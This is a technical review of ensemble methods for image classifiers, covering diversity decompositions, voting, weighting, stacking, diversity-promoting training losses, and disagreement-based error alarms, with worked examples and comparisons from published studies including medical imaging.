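Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, define predictive diversity as the average loss of the members minus the loss of their averaged prediction. For squared error, Krogh and Vedelsby showed in 1994 that this gap equals the members' spread around their average. If qᵢ is member i's estimate, q̄ the average estimate and y the correct value, then

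(q̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ(qᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ(qᵢ − q̄)².

The last term cannot be negative, so the average prediction never has a higher squared error than its members do on average, but it can easily have a higher one than the best member. Suppose a lesion is malignant, and two networks put the probability of malignancy at 0.9 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.25. The average prediction of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16, which is lower than that mean but much higher than the first network's error.

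In this example the predictive diversity is 0.09 whether the lesion is malignant or benign. Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. With this loss the gap depends on the label, and for the same two estimates it is 0.14 if the lesion is malignant and 0.41 if it is benign. Replacing the ordinary average with a normalised geometric mean makes the gap independent of the label, at 0.24 in this example. The normalised geometric mean multiplies the members' probabilities, takes the Mth root and rescales the results to sum to 1.

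Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, derive a general version of this result for losses that include squared error and cross-entropy. Each such loss has its own matching way of averaging, and for an ensemble combined in that way,

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Noise is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have. Bias is the loss of a network's typical prediction across many training runs, and variance is how much its predictions differ between those runs. Diversity is the expected spread of the members' predictions around the ensemble's prediction.

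More diversity doesn't always make an ensemble better, even though the diversity term has a minus sign, because anything that makes the members more diverse may also change their bias and variance. Wood and colleagues compared bagged ensembles of small and larger networks on handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the larger ones made the better ensemble because their bias and variance were lower. Abe and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 1,000 ensembles drawn from 304 image networks. Mixing architectures helped slightly, but choosing more powerful members helped much more, even though those members were less diverse.

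### Majority voting

Voting uses only each member's label, and whether it helps depends on which label is correct. Suppose two of three networks label a lesion "benign" and the third labels it "malignant". If the lesion is benign, voting lowers the error rate from the members' average of 1/3 to 0. If it is malignant, the networks disagree just as much, but voting raises the error rate from 2/3 to 1.

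Wood and colleagues prove that, when the score counts only right and wrong labels, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error depends on the true label under any combination rule. Disagreement alone therefore cannot determine the gain from ensembling, and the ensemble can have a higher error than its members' average.

Voting works best when errors are independent. *Popular Ensemble Methods* cites a 1990 proof by Hansen and Salamon that the vote's error falls to zero as the number of members grows, if the members err independently and each is wrong less than half the time. In a two-category task, a vote among five independent members, each with a 20% error rate, would be wrong on 5.8% of images.

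At the other extreme, the vote's error rate can approach twice the members' average. This happens when every image that any member gets wrong is one that a bare majority gets wrong. Suppose three of five members are wrong on each of 100 images, and none is wrong on any other image. The members average 60 errors each, but the vote makes 100.

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, give a condition called competence, under which an ensemble's vote is never worse than its average member. Roughly, narrow majorities for the right answer must be at least as common as equally narrow majorities against it, whatever cutoff defines "narrow". The condition held for every kind of ensemble they tested, including image networks and random forests. A competent ensemble's vote can still be worse than its best member.

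They also relate the gain to the members' average disagreement divided by their average error rate. For a competent ensemble, the relative reduction in error cannot exceed this ratio. In their experiments, gains were small when the ratio was below 1, as it often was for networks that fit their training images perfectly. It was also below 1 on all seven text tasks for which they fine-tuned 25 separately pre-trained copies of the language model BERT.

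The CIFAR-100 ensembles of Sadrtdinov and colleagues fit this pattern, although they averaged probabilities instead of voting. With one checkpoint, the ratio was 0.60 and combining the members reduced errors by about 8%. With five, the ratio was 0.83 and the reduction was about 15%.

*How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) defines another ratio, polarization. It is the share of images on which more than half of the members are wrong, divided by the average joint failure rate of two members drawn at random, where the same member may be drawn twice. In the earlier example of three classifiers with φ = 0.56 between every pair, polarization is 0.82 if the vote is wrong on 6% of the images and 1.91 if it is wrong on 14%.

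Real networks varied much less. Kim and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with many different settings, and the polarization usually stayed near 4/3, including on a newer set of test images. For ensembles like these, a developer can therefore estimate how often a majority will be wrong from how often two members fail together. Theory only partly supports the value of 4/3, and these networks were not fine-tuned from large pre-trained checkpoints, so a developer should check it on their own task before relying on it.

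### Choosing weights

A weighted average can give more influence to better members, but the best weights also depend on the correlation between errors. For two members whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, let the weights be w and 1 − w. The variance of the combined error is

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight for the first member:

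w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Suppose the first member's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the second's have a standard deviation of 1.2. The better member alone then has an error variance of 1.

| Correlation ρ | Best weights | Variance, best weights | Variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.997 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 and −0.29 | 0.98 | 1.15 |

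With a correlation of 0.2, adding the weaker member helps, and equal weights do almost as well as the best weights. At 0.8, the best weights reduce the variance by only 0.3%, and equal weights make the ensemble worse than its better member. In this example, equal weights help only if the correlation is below 0.65.

When the correlation between the two members' errors is above σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.83 here, the weaker member's best weight is negative. The two members then share most of their error, and the weaker one has more of it, so subtracting a little of its prediction cancels some of the shared part.

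Negative weights are risky because they depend on an accurate estimate of the correlation. Suppose a developer estimates ρ at 0.9 and chooses weights of 1.29 and −0.29, expecting a variance 2% lower than that of the better member alone. If the correlation is really 0.6 on the images the system meets in use, the variance is 1.24, which is 24% higher than that of the better member. Negative weights can also produce combined probabilities below 0 or above 1, so many developers allow only positive weights.

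A common shortcut is to weight each member by its accuracy. This ignores the correlations between the members' errors, and it gives nearly the same result as an unweighted average when the members are about equally accurate.

### Stacking

In stacking, a second model learns the combination rule from examples. Suppose that three networks each give probabilities for seven kinds of skin lesion. The second model receives all 21 numbers. If it is a logistic regression, it computes a score for each category c,

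s_c = b_c + Σᵢ Σₖ a_cik pᵢₖ,

where pᵢₖ is the probability that network i gives to category k. The category with the highest score becomes the answer. A fixed weighted average is a special case, in which each category's score uses only the probabilities for that same category and each network has one weight throughout. The average has three weights, whereas this second model has 154 adjustable numbers.

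The additional numbers let the second model weight each network differently for different categories. If a network often raises false alarms for melanoma, the second model can give little weight to its melanoma probability and more to its probabilities for other lesions.

Stacking can correct some errors that all the members make. Suppose one network predicts "mole" and the other "keratosis" on 100 validation images, 70 of which show melanomas. The second model can learn to predict "melanoma" given these two outputs, and be right on the 70 images that both networks got wrong. A majority vote cannot do this, because no member predicted melanoma. But the correction only works on new images if the errors follow the same pattern there. If a melanoma and a harmless mole produce the same outputs from every network, the second model cannot distinguish them.

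### Training the second model

The second model needs to be trained on predictions like those the networks will make on new images. A fine-tuned network may be right on nearly all the images it trained on, so its predictions on them overstate its reliability. For example, one network might be right on 100% of its training images but only 80% of new ones, while another is right on 95% and 90%. A second model trained on predictions for the training images would learn to favor the first network, even though the other is more accurate on new images. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the training images makes later results look better than they should.

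Out-of-fold predictions avoid this problem. The developer trains copies of every network by five-fold cross-validation and records each copy's predictions on the fold left out of its training. This gives every training image predictions from networks that did not train on it, and the second model learns from these. The developer then usually retrains each network once on all the images for deployment.

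Related images have to stay in the same fold. If photographs of one patient appear in different folds, a network can recognise the patient's skin instead of the disease. A checkpoint's pre-training data may also have included the held-out images, particularly if its developers collected images from the web, and dividing the data into folds cannot undo that.

Training five copies of every network takes a lot of computing time. A developer can instead train each network once and set aside some labelled images for the second model. This leaves fewer images for training the networks, and the second model may have very few errors to learn from. For example, a network that is wrong on 3% of 290 set-aside images makes only about nine errors. A second model with many parameters can fit those nine closely without learning anything that applies to other images. Penalizing large weights or choosing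 a simpler rule reduces this risk.

Poor calibration can also distort a combined prediction. A well-calibrated network is right on, for example, 80% of the images for which it gives its answer a probability of 0.8. An overconfident network has too much influence on an average. If one network gives the wrong category a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.20, the average is 0.59, so the ensemble chooses the wrong category.

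Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a number t before converting them to probabilities. In this example, a t of 3 lowers the first network's probability from 0.98 to 0.79. The average is then 0.49, so in a two-category task the ensemble now chooses the correct label. The first network still gives the same wrong label, so temperature scaling has changed the ensemble's answer without correcting any member's error.

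### Comparisons on medical images

Müller, Soto-Rey and Kramer (2022), in *An Analysis on Ensemble Learning optimized Medical Image Classification*, compared combination rules on four medical data sets. They fine-tuned nine network designs from ImageNet weights, training each on 65% of the images. They used 10% to monitor training, another 10% for the combination rules and the remaining 15% for testing. The rules therefore learned from predictions on images that the networks had not trained on.

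The researchers call any combination of different architectures "stacking", even a plain average. They report a gain of up to 13%, but this compares the median score of the combination rules with the median score of the single networks, one of which was a small design that performed very badly. A developer would more likely want to know whether an ensemble beats the best single network. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the categories. A classifier's F1 score for a category is high when it finds most true cases and raises few false alarms.

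| Images | Median single network | Best single network, chosen on held-out images | Plain average | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Skin lesions | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Retinas | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The gain on skin lesions was large by either comparison. On chest X-rays, the ensemble did no better than the best single network, which scored 0.99 on the test images. The test set had only 435 X-rays, so small differences in score depend on a few images.

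Weighting each network by its F1 score gave the same F1 score as the plain average on every data set, to two decimal places. More complex rules rarely did better and sometimes did much worse. On skin lesions, a decision tree scored 0.67, while the best single network scored 0.76. On retinas, a naive Bayes classifier scored 0.36, while the best single network scored 0.45.

The choice of rule also affected which errors remained. On the retinal images, logistic regression had higher accuracy than the plain average (0.92 versus 0.87) but lower sensitivity, the share of true cases found (0.45 versus 0.53). Choosing the rule by accuracy alone would therefore have meant missing more disease. Müller and colleagues suggest that the networks' training, which gave more weight to rare categories, still influenced the plain average, whereas the logistic regression was trained without such weighting.

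In a separate experiment, the researchers trained five copies of each network design on different folds and combined the copies. They call this bagging, although it doesn't use bootstrap samples. The combined copies of EfficientNetB4, the best design, scored 0.80 on skin lesions and 0.48 on retinas, slightly less than the mixed ensemble. Training all the copies took 1,002 hours, compared with 213 for the original networks. Out-of-fold stacking would take a similar amount of time.

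### Comparisons on other images

Sarkar and colleagues, whose CIFAR-100 results appeared earlier, also compared averaging and stacking on six other data sets. Stacking was more accurate on all six, but usually only slightly. The margin was 0.63 percentage points on a reduced version of ImageNet, 0.26 on CIFAR-10, 0.32 on tomato leaves and 0.18 on chest X-rays. On photographs of Indian food it was 1.58 points, or about nine of roughly 550 test images.

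This advantage is less certain than it looks. The researchers describe only a training set and a test set, with no separate images or out-of-fold predictions for the second model. They also say they calculated the weighted ensemble's accuracy as a weighted sum of the members' accuracies. That sum would not measure the accuracy of the ensemble's own predictions, so their results for weighting are hard to use.

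*Synergy and Diversity in CLIP* (Rodriguez-Opazo, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison of ways to combine nine versions of CLIP, tested on 21 data sets. The nine networks had different architectures but the same pre-training images and objective. Two of the methods were majority voting and averaging the networks' raw scores. A third, Super Learner, learned one fixed weight per network for each data set. The paper's own method used a small neural network to choose new weights for each image from the CLIP encoders' features.

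The researchers first tested the rules on CLIP's zero-shot predictions, which CLIP makes by comparing an image with the category names. They then trained a readout on each encoder and repeated the test. The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to the best single network, in percentage points, with the range across data sets in brackets.

| Rule | Zero-shot predictions | Trained readouts |
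|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −0.3 (−9.0 to 5.1) | −0.3 (−2.0 to 5.1) |
| Average of scores | 0.5 (−4.1 to 6.7) | 1.3 (−1.5 to 5.0) |
| Super Learner | 3.3 (0.1 to 8.8) | 1.6 (0.0 to 5.4) |
| Weights chosen per image | 9.1 (0.1 to 39.1) | 1.6 (0.0 to 8.1) |

Voting was worse on average than the best single network, probably because the weaker versions of CLIP could outvote the stronger ones. The learned rules did better, and choosing weights per image did best on zero-shot predictions. However, the learned rules, unlike the single networks, used labelled images from the target task, so part of the gain may come from the labels. Once every network had a trained readout, choosing weights per image gained no more on average than using fixed weights.

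The researchers trained the readouts on 90% of the training images and the weights on the other 10%, which avoids the leakage described above. Learned rules could still fail badly. A mixture of experts, which learns to send each image to suitable networks, lost 20.9 points on one data set.

Calibrating each network before averaging improved the zero-shot ensembles on all but four data sets, but with trained readouts it lowered the average gain from 1.3 to 0.8 points.

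Neither Müller and colleagues nor Sarkar and colleagues report how strongly the networks' errors were correlated, so their results cannot show whether ensembles gained more on some tasks because the errors overlapped less or because the rules suited those tasks better. Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues count how many images different groups of networks classified correctly, but they do not report φ either.

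### How much of the possible gain ensembles achieve

If someone could always pick a member that was right, the ensemble would fail only when all its members did.

Averaging achieved about a third of the gain that perfect selection would have brought for the five re-seeded ImageNet networks in Lee and colleagues' second design, and a little over a quarter for their CIFAR-10 networks.

CLIP ensembles also leave room for improvement. The best of the nine networks was right on 76.6% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images (38,285), and at least one network was right on 89.0% (44,506). *Unveiling Backbone Effects in CLIP* (Rodriguez-Opazo, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of five of these networks, found 75.5% for the best and 85.3% for at least one. On one set of satellite images, perfectly selecting among the nine networks for each image would have added 43.5 points to the best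 network's zero-shot accuracy, and choosing weights for each image added 39.1.

The share of images that at least one member classifies correctly can mislead, because it rises with every added member, even one that guesses at random. If nine classifiers guessed at random between two categories, at least one would be right on 99.8% of images, but their majority vote would be right on only half. A high share therefore does not show that any practical rule for combining predictions could identify the member that is right.

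### The errors that remain

All nine CLIP networks were wrong on 5,494 ImageNet images, which make up 47% of the best network's errors. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on about one image.

*Trivial or impossible* reports a similar concentration among 13 ImageNet networks that differed in one aspect of their training or design at a time. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all were wrong on 14.3%. The average network was wrong on 31%, so all 13 shared nearly half of its errors. A vote could change the outcome only on the remaining 37.5%, where some networks were right and others wrong. Among 11 much more varied networks, including CLIP and a vision transformer, at least 10 were wrong on 11.5% of the images.

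When the researchers removed the images that all the networks got right or all got wrong, error consistency fell sharply, in some cases to near zero. Part of this fall is automatic, because they removed only images on which all the networks agreed. The fall does not show that the networks err independently on the images a system would classify in use.

Members often give the same wrong label too. In the CIFAR-100 results of Sadrtdinov and colleagues, two members fine-tuned from one checkpoint gave the same label on about 90.6% of the images, but each was right on only 84.5%. They must therefore have chosen the same wrong label, out of 99 possible ones, on at least 6% of the images. For two members from different checkpoints, the minimum was a little under 3%. If members erred independently and picked their wrong labels at random, the figure would be about 0.02%.

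According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because networks usually confuse similar categories. They tend to mistake a dog for another animal, for example, rather than for a car or an aeroplane. In a task with many categories, the right answer can win with a minority of the votes if the wrong votes are spread widely, but it can lose if they are concentrated on one or two similar categories.

The errors that remain after combining predictions are partly predictable from the images. In an experiment for *Trivial or impossible*, people saw pairs of photographs, one that every network classified correctly and one that every network got wrong. They picked out the easier one 81% of the time. Wrong test labels accounted for only a small share of the images that every network got wrong.

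## Training networks to make different errors

A developer can add a term to the training loss that rewards an ensemble's members for differing. This usually lowers the correlation between their predictions, but it reduces joint failures only if it doesn't lower the members' accuracy too much.

### Negative correlation learning

The idea began with networks that estimate a quantity rather than choose a category. In 1996, Rosen trained such networks one after another and penalised each for errors that correlated with those of the earlier ones. Liu and Yao then trained all the networks in parallel and named the method negative correlation learning (*Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, 1999).

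Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, connected the method to Krogh and Vedelsby's result that an ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their spread. If fᵢ is member i's estimate, f̄ the average estimate and t the correct value, the training loss is

L = (1/M) Σ(fᵢ − t)² − κ(1/M) Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²,

where κ runs from 0 to 1. Training moves each estimate in proportion to

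−[(fᵢ − t) − κ(fᵢ − f̄)].

Suppose the correct value is 1 and two members estimate 0.9 and 0.5. With κ = 0, each member trains separately, and the pushes are 0.1 and 0.5. With κ = 0.5, they are 0.2 and 0.4. With κ = 1, both are 0.3, because each push depends only on the error of the average. If both estimates rise by 0.3, they become 1.2 and 0.8. Their average is then 1, so training stops correcting them, although both are still wrong.

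For classifiers, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, write the loss as

L = average member loss − β × diversity = (1 − β) × average member loss + β × ensemble loss.

Diversity here is the predictive diversity defined earlier, and β has the same role as κ. Setting β to 0 trains the members separately, and setting it to 1 trains them jointly, as a single network. If β is above 1, the loss has no lower bound. One member can become more and more wrong, which raises the average member loss without limit, while accurate members keep the ensemble loss bounded, so the total keeps falling.

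### Why agreement counts against correct members

A diversity term of this kind is zero whenever all the members give the same probabilities, whether they are right or wrong. If three members each give a probability of 0.98 to the correct category, their diversity can increase only if at least one of them becomes less confident. If one drops to 0.60, diversity rises from 0 to 0.025, but the ensemble's cross-entropy loss rises from 0.02 to 0.16.

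With β at or below 1, the total loss is still lowest when every member is right, but the diversity term weakens the correction of a member that is wrong alone. If two members give the correct category a probability of 0.98 and the third gives it 0.20, the average is 0.72. Joint training then corrects the third member only 28% as strongly (0.20/0.72) as separate training would, because the other two members already compensate for its mistake.

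Accurate members also have to agree for a purely mathematical reason. Li, Paffenroth and Berthiaume (2021), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, prove that if N members' predictions have an average correlation r_T with the correct labels and r_L with one another, then

r_T ≤ √{[(N − 1)r_L + 1]/N}.

Five members with an r_T of 0.9 must therefore have an r_L of at least 0.76. Their errors could still be independent, because r_L measures agreement on all images, including those that every member gets right. A penalty on r_L thus discourages agreement on correct answers as well as shared errors.

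Abe and colleagues found that a diversity term increased diversity mostly on test images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. They point out that a term affecting only the errors would amount to a perfect error detector.

### Separate training data

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) first tried to make networks' errors differ without changing the loss. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. The two networks in a pair could differ in training images, architecture or initialiser (the rule for drawing the starting weights). When the training images differed, each network was trained on a separate half of the set. The joint failure rates below are calculated from the published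 figures, assuming that both networks in a pair were equally accurate.

| What differs | EMNIST: φ | Accuracy | Joint failure rate | CIFAR-10: φ | Accuracy | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Initialiser | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.2% | 23% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 23% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |
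| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Training the networks on separate images clearly lowered their error correlation, but they did not fail together less often. Their lower accuracy cancelled the benefit on EMNIST and outweighed it on CIFAR-10. The reason for the lower accuracy is unclear, because the researchers say that every network in the comparison trained on only half of the images.

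Changing the architecture or the initialiser had almost no effect. The new architecture only added a third convolutional layer to a network with two, so the result is weak evidence about larger differences in design.

### Penalising the same wrong answer

Gottschalk and colleagues then tried a penalty that applies only to errors. When the first network mislabels an image, the penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the second network's probability for the same wrong label. The same rule applies with the networks reversed. If the first network reads an "a" as an "o" and the second gives "o" a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 1.61. If the second gives "o" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 0.11. Agreement on correct answers is not penalised, but the penalty is also small when the second network reads the "a" as a "q", even though both networks are wrong.

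The researchers multiplied the penalty by a weight λ and added it to the ordinary loss. On EMNIST, a λ of 7.5 lowered the error correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's "joint accuracy" by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. The paper first defines joint accuracy as the share of images that at least one network gets right, and later as the accuracy of the combined prediction. The 93.5% figure fits the first definition, since the ordinary pair in the table has a joint failure rate of 6.5%. If that definition applies, the mild penalty removed roughly one joint failure in seven.

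Setting λ to 200 brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. Even with independent errors, two networks with 72% accuracy would both be wrong on 7.8% of the images, more than the 6.5% for the ordinary pair.

The researchers also tried penalising the correlation between errors directly. This made the correlation negative but improved the ensemble less than the first penalty did. Other losses, designed to make the networks' outputs independent or negatively correlated, made training hard to control.

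### Five networks and five viewpoints

Gottschalk and colleagues repeated the experiment with ensembles of five networks. In one version, all five received the same handwritten letters. In another, each network received views of three-dimensional digits from its own fixed angle, as a simplified model of a car with several sensors.

| Task | λ | Average φ | Accuracy of single networks | At least one right | At least three right | Combined accuracy |
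|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Trained separately | 0.67 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Letters | 10 | 0.53 | 85–91% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| Letters | 100 | 0.43 | 39–91% | 93% | 64% | 90% |
| Digits, five angles | Trained separately | 0.24 | 70–82% | 97% | 82% | 89% |
| Digits, five angles | 10 | 0.22 | 64–73% | 96% | 75% | 86% |
| Digits, five angles | 100 | 0.15 | 17–75% | 88% | 22% | 79% |

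On letters, the strong penalty left one network as accurate as before and made the others much worse. The combined accuracy barely shows this, because one confident, accurate network can still determine the answer when probabilities are averaged. With the penalty, a system that needs three of the five networks to be right would have failed on 36% of the images, up from 8%. The less accurate networks also made many of their errors on the same images, so the low average φ did not mean that every pair had become less alike.

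Giving each network a different viewpoint lowered φ to about 0.25 without a penalty, a much larger reduction than the penalty had achieved. Each network was less accurate than the letter networks, partly because the task was different, but all five were wrong on only 3% of the images. Adding a penalty did not improve on this. Each view shows details that another hides, so the networks had different information even without a change to the loss.

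Even these errors were far from independent. If they had been, the joint failure rate would have been the product of the five error rates, about 0.1%, but the observed rate was 3%. The experiment used simulated digits, so it does not show what would happen with a real camera and laser scanner.

### Small and large networks

Abe and colleagues tested diversity terms on a much larger scale. They trained 574 ensembles with six architectures on four image datasets, using four measures of diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%.

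On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks had 71.5% accuracy. Adding a diversity term equivalent to a β of 0.5 reduced this to 71.1%, and one equivalent to 0.9 reduced it to 70.2%. The term made the members more diverse on test images, as intended, but the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain in diversity.

The researchers attribute the difference to how often the networks are already right and confident. Small networks make many unsure or mistaken predictions, which an ensemble can improve if its members differ. Most of a large network's predictions are correct and confident, and more diversity can only weaken those. Two other results support this explanation. A diversity term could help large networks that estimated quantities, because an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low. The term also did less harm to large classifiers when the rest of their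 loss discouraged very confident predictions.

*Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling* (Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik, 2020) had reached a similar conclusion, recommending joint training for small networks and something closer to separate training for large ones. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (Reeve and Brown, 2018) describes the diversity penalty as a kind of inverse regularisation. Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data, and the diversity penalty loosens that limit. This may help a small network that fits its data too loosely but harm a large one that already fits very closely.

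### Accuracy against diversity

Choosing among trained networks involves a similar trade-off between the strength of the members and their diversity. In the more than 1,000 ensembles that Abe and colleagues built this way, using stronger members helped more than mixing architectures did. Random forests, by contrast, performed best when they were most diverse.

More accurate networks can also fail together less often, even when they share more of their errors. In a hypothetical example, two networks are each wrong on 20% of images, with an error correlation φ of 0.3, so both are wrong on 8.8%. Two stronger networks are both wrong on the same 8% of images and make no other errors. The stronger pair fails together slightly less often, even though its second network contributes nothing. But multiplying its error rates would give 0.64%, understating the joint failure rate by a factor of 12.5.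 Choosing networks for accuracy can therefore improve a system while making the independence assumption less accurate. Abe and colleagues measured accuracy and predictive diversity, so their results do not show how often this happens in practice.

### Diversity that is only apparent

Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training, with β at 1, does much worse than separate training, although in principle it should suit an ensemble best because it minimises the ensemble's own loss. Separate training did better for all eight kinds of network they trained from scratch on ImageNet. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy with separate training and 62.7% with joint training. For five SqueezeNets, which are smaller, the figures were 56.3% and 42.7%.

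They attribute this to an effect they call "learner collusion". Training can shift members' estimates in opposite directions without changing their average, as in the earlier example with estimates of 1.2 and 0.8. The members then look diverse, although they may contain the same information.

The researchers tested this with networks that predicted quantities from tabular data. They subtracted from each member its average offset from the ensemble. This left the ensemble's predictions unchanged but removed about half of the apparent diversity of jointly trained members. Removing some of the members also sharply increased the ensemble's error, because the remaining members' offsets no longer cancelled out. Both effects appeared mainly as β approached 1. On CIFAR images, joint training also widened the gap between loss on training images and loss on new ones.

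A similar effect could mislead a safety evaluation. Suppose two classifiers give every lesion the same score, but one calls a lesion malignant above 0.2 and the other above 0.8. They disagree on every lesion that scores between these values, so exactly one is wrong each time. Their error correlation may be low or even negative, although one network with two thresholds would give the same results. Both miss every malignant lesion that scores below 0.2. Comparing the classifiers' scores, as well as their right and wrong answers, would reveal the duplication.

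### Why different pre-training can still help

These results need not contradict the gains from differently pre-trained networks, because the comparisons are different. A diversity term has to create differences between networks that learn from the same images, and large networks usually lose accuracy as a result. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, and the most different ones had learned from other data. Those networks added new information without a matching loss of accuracy. Abe and colleagues' own results agree with this, since mixed ensembles did better when member performance was equal. Their review of earlier work also lists additional training data as an exception to the general failure of diversity methods.

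Separately pre-trained networks also start with weights much further apart than ordinary fine-tuning moves them. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) found that the weights of fine-tuned networks stayed about ten times closer to those of their own checkpoint than the checkpoints' weights were to one another. The distance between weights does not, however, measure how many errors networks share.

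### Diversity methods for pre-trained networks

Li, Paffenroth and Berthiaume applied their correlation penalty to networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They first fine-tuned three different networks on CIFAR-10. The best of the three had an error rate of 6.43%. They then trained the three together, with a loss that rewarded correlation with the correct labels and penalised correlation between the networks' predictions. With a light penalty, the ensemble's error rate was 5.76%. Tripling the penalty raised the error rate to 6.50%, slightly worse than the best single network.

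The light penalty also did better than ordinary joint training, which gave 7.78%, but Jeffares and colleagues showed that joint training is a weak baseline. The penalty study does not compare its ensemble with a plain average of the three fine-tuned networks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the penalty.

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Negative Correlation Classification*, report a small accuracy gain with large networks, contrary to the general pattern. They divided the final features of one shared ResNet-50 into eight sets and trained a classifier on each, with a diversity term. This reached 79.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.4% for a standard ResNet-50 and 78.4% for a deep ensemble. All eight classifiers depend on the same earlier layers, so the gain is not evidence that they fail independently.

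More recent methods build several ensemble members from one pre-trained vision model, training only a small number of parameters for each. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) starts from a vision transformer pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet. It trains several sets of LoRA weights on the same transformer, encourages them to differ, and averages the resulting predictions. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) shares more of the weights between members. Any weight matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength given to each direction. The members share a frozen DINO encoder's directions and learn only their own strengths and readouts. They can therefore emphasise different features, but none of them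 can use a direction that the shared matrices lack.

The pre-trained model may supply most of the variety in methods that train networks to make different errors. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a 2022 method by Teney and colleagues that trains several readouts on one fixed encoder and forces them to be orthogonal, so that each relies on a different combination of features. The method failed without a pre-trained encoder.

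## Unfamiliar images and disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between classifiers can warn of an error even when no combination rule could correct it. In a disagreement alarm, two classifiers label every image, and the system acts on the label only if they agree. Otherwise it passes the image to a person or, in a machine such as a car, slows down or stops. The alarm does not need correct labels while the system is in use, but it does not go off when both classifiers make the same mistake.

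### Missed errors and false alarms

Classifiers A and B from the two-by-two table are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and both are wrong on 60 of them. Suppose they give the same wrong label on 45 of those 60. Using disagreement as an alarm then misses 45 of each classifier's 100 errors.

The disagreement alarm goes off on 95 images. On 80 of them only one classifier is right, and on the other 15 both are wrong but give different labels. If the system normally relies on A, 55 of these alarms catch an error and 40 are false alarms, because A was right. If a person reviewed these images, 9.5% of the total, and always gave the correct label, the system's errors would fall from 100 to 45. In a task with only two categories, the alarm would miss all 60 shared errors, because two wrong classifiers would always give the same label.

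If A and B made independent errors, they would both be wrong on only ten images, so the alarm would miss at most ten errors. But it would go off on at least 180 images, and 90 of those would be false alarms. Less correlated classifiers therefore make the alarm miss fewer errors but go off more often. Adding a third classifier has a similar effect. The alarm then stays silent only when all three labels match, so it misses no more errors than before and goes off at least as often.

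*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) tested this kind of alarm on 10,000 handwritten digits. It used a simple fully connected network and a more accurate convolutional one, each in versions that store numbers with different precision. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published percentages.

| Main classifier | Second classifier | Errors by main classifier | Errors missed | Alarms | False alarms |
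|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Fully connected, different precision | 160 | 112 | 73 | 25 |
| Convolutional | Convolutional, different precision | 42 | 24 | 30 | 12 |
| Convolutional | Fully connected | 42 | 19 | 158 | 135 |

The two fully connected networks made mostly the same mistakes, and the alarm missed 70% of the main classifier's errors. For the convolutional network, a partner of a different design caught five more errors than a partner of the same design, but it raised false alarms from 12 to 135. Most of the additional alarms came from the partner's own mistakes. The five-error difference is also too small to show that changing the design helped.

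These were tiny networks on an easy task, but the CIFAR-100 results of Sadrtdinov and colleagues show that pre-trained networks also repeat each other's wrong labels. An alarm triggered by disagreement between two members of those ensembles would have missed at least 40% of either member's errors if both came from the same checkpoint, and at least 17% if they came from different checkpoints.

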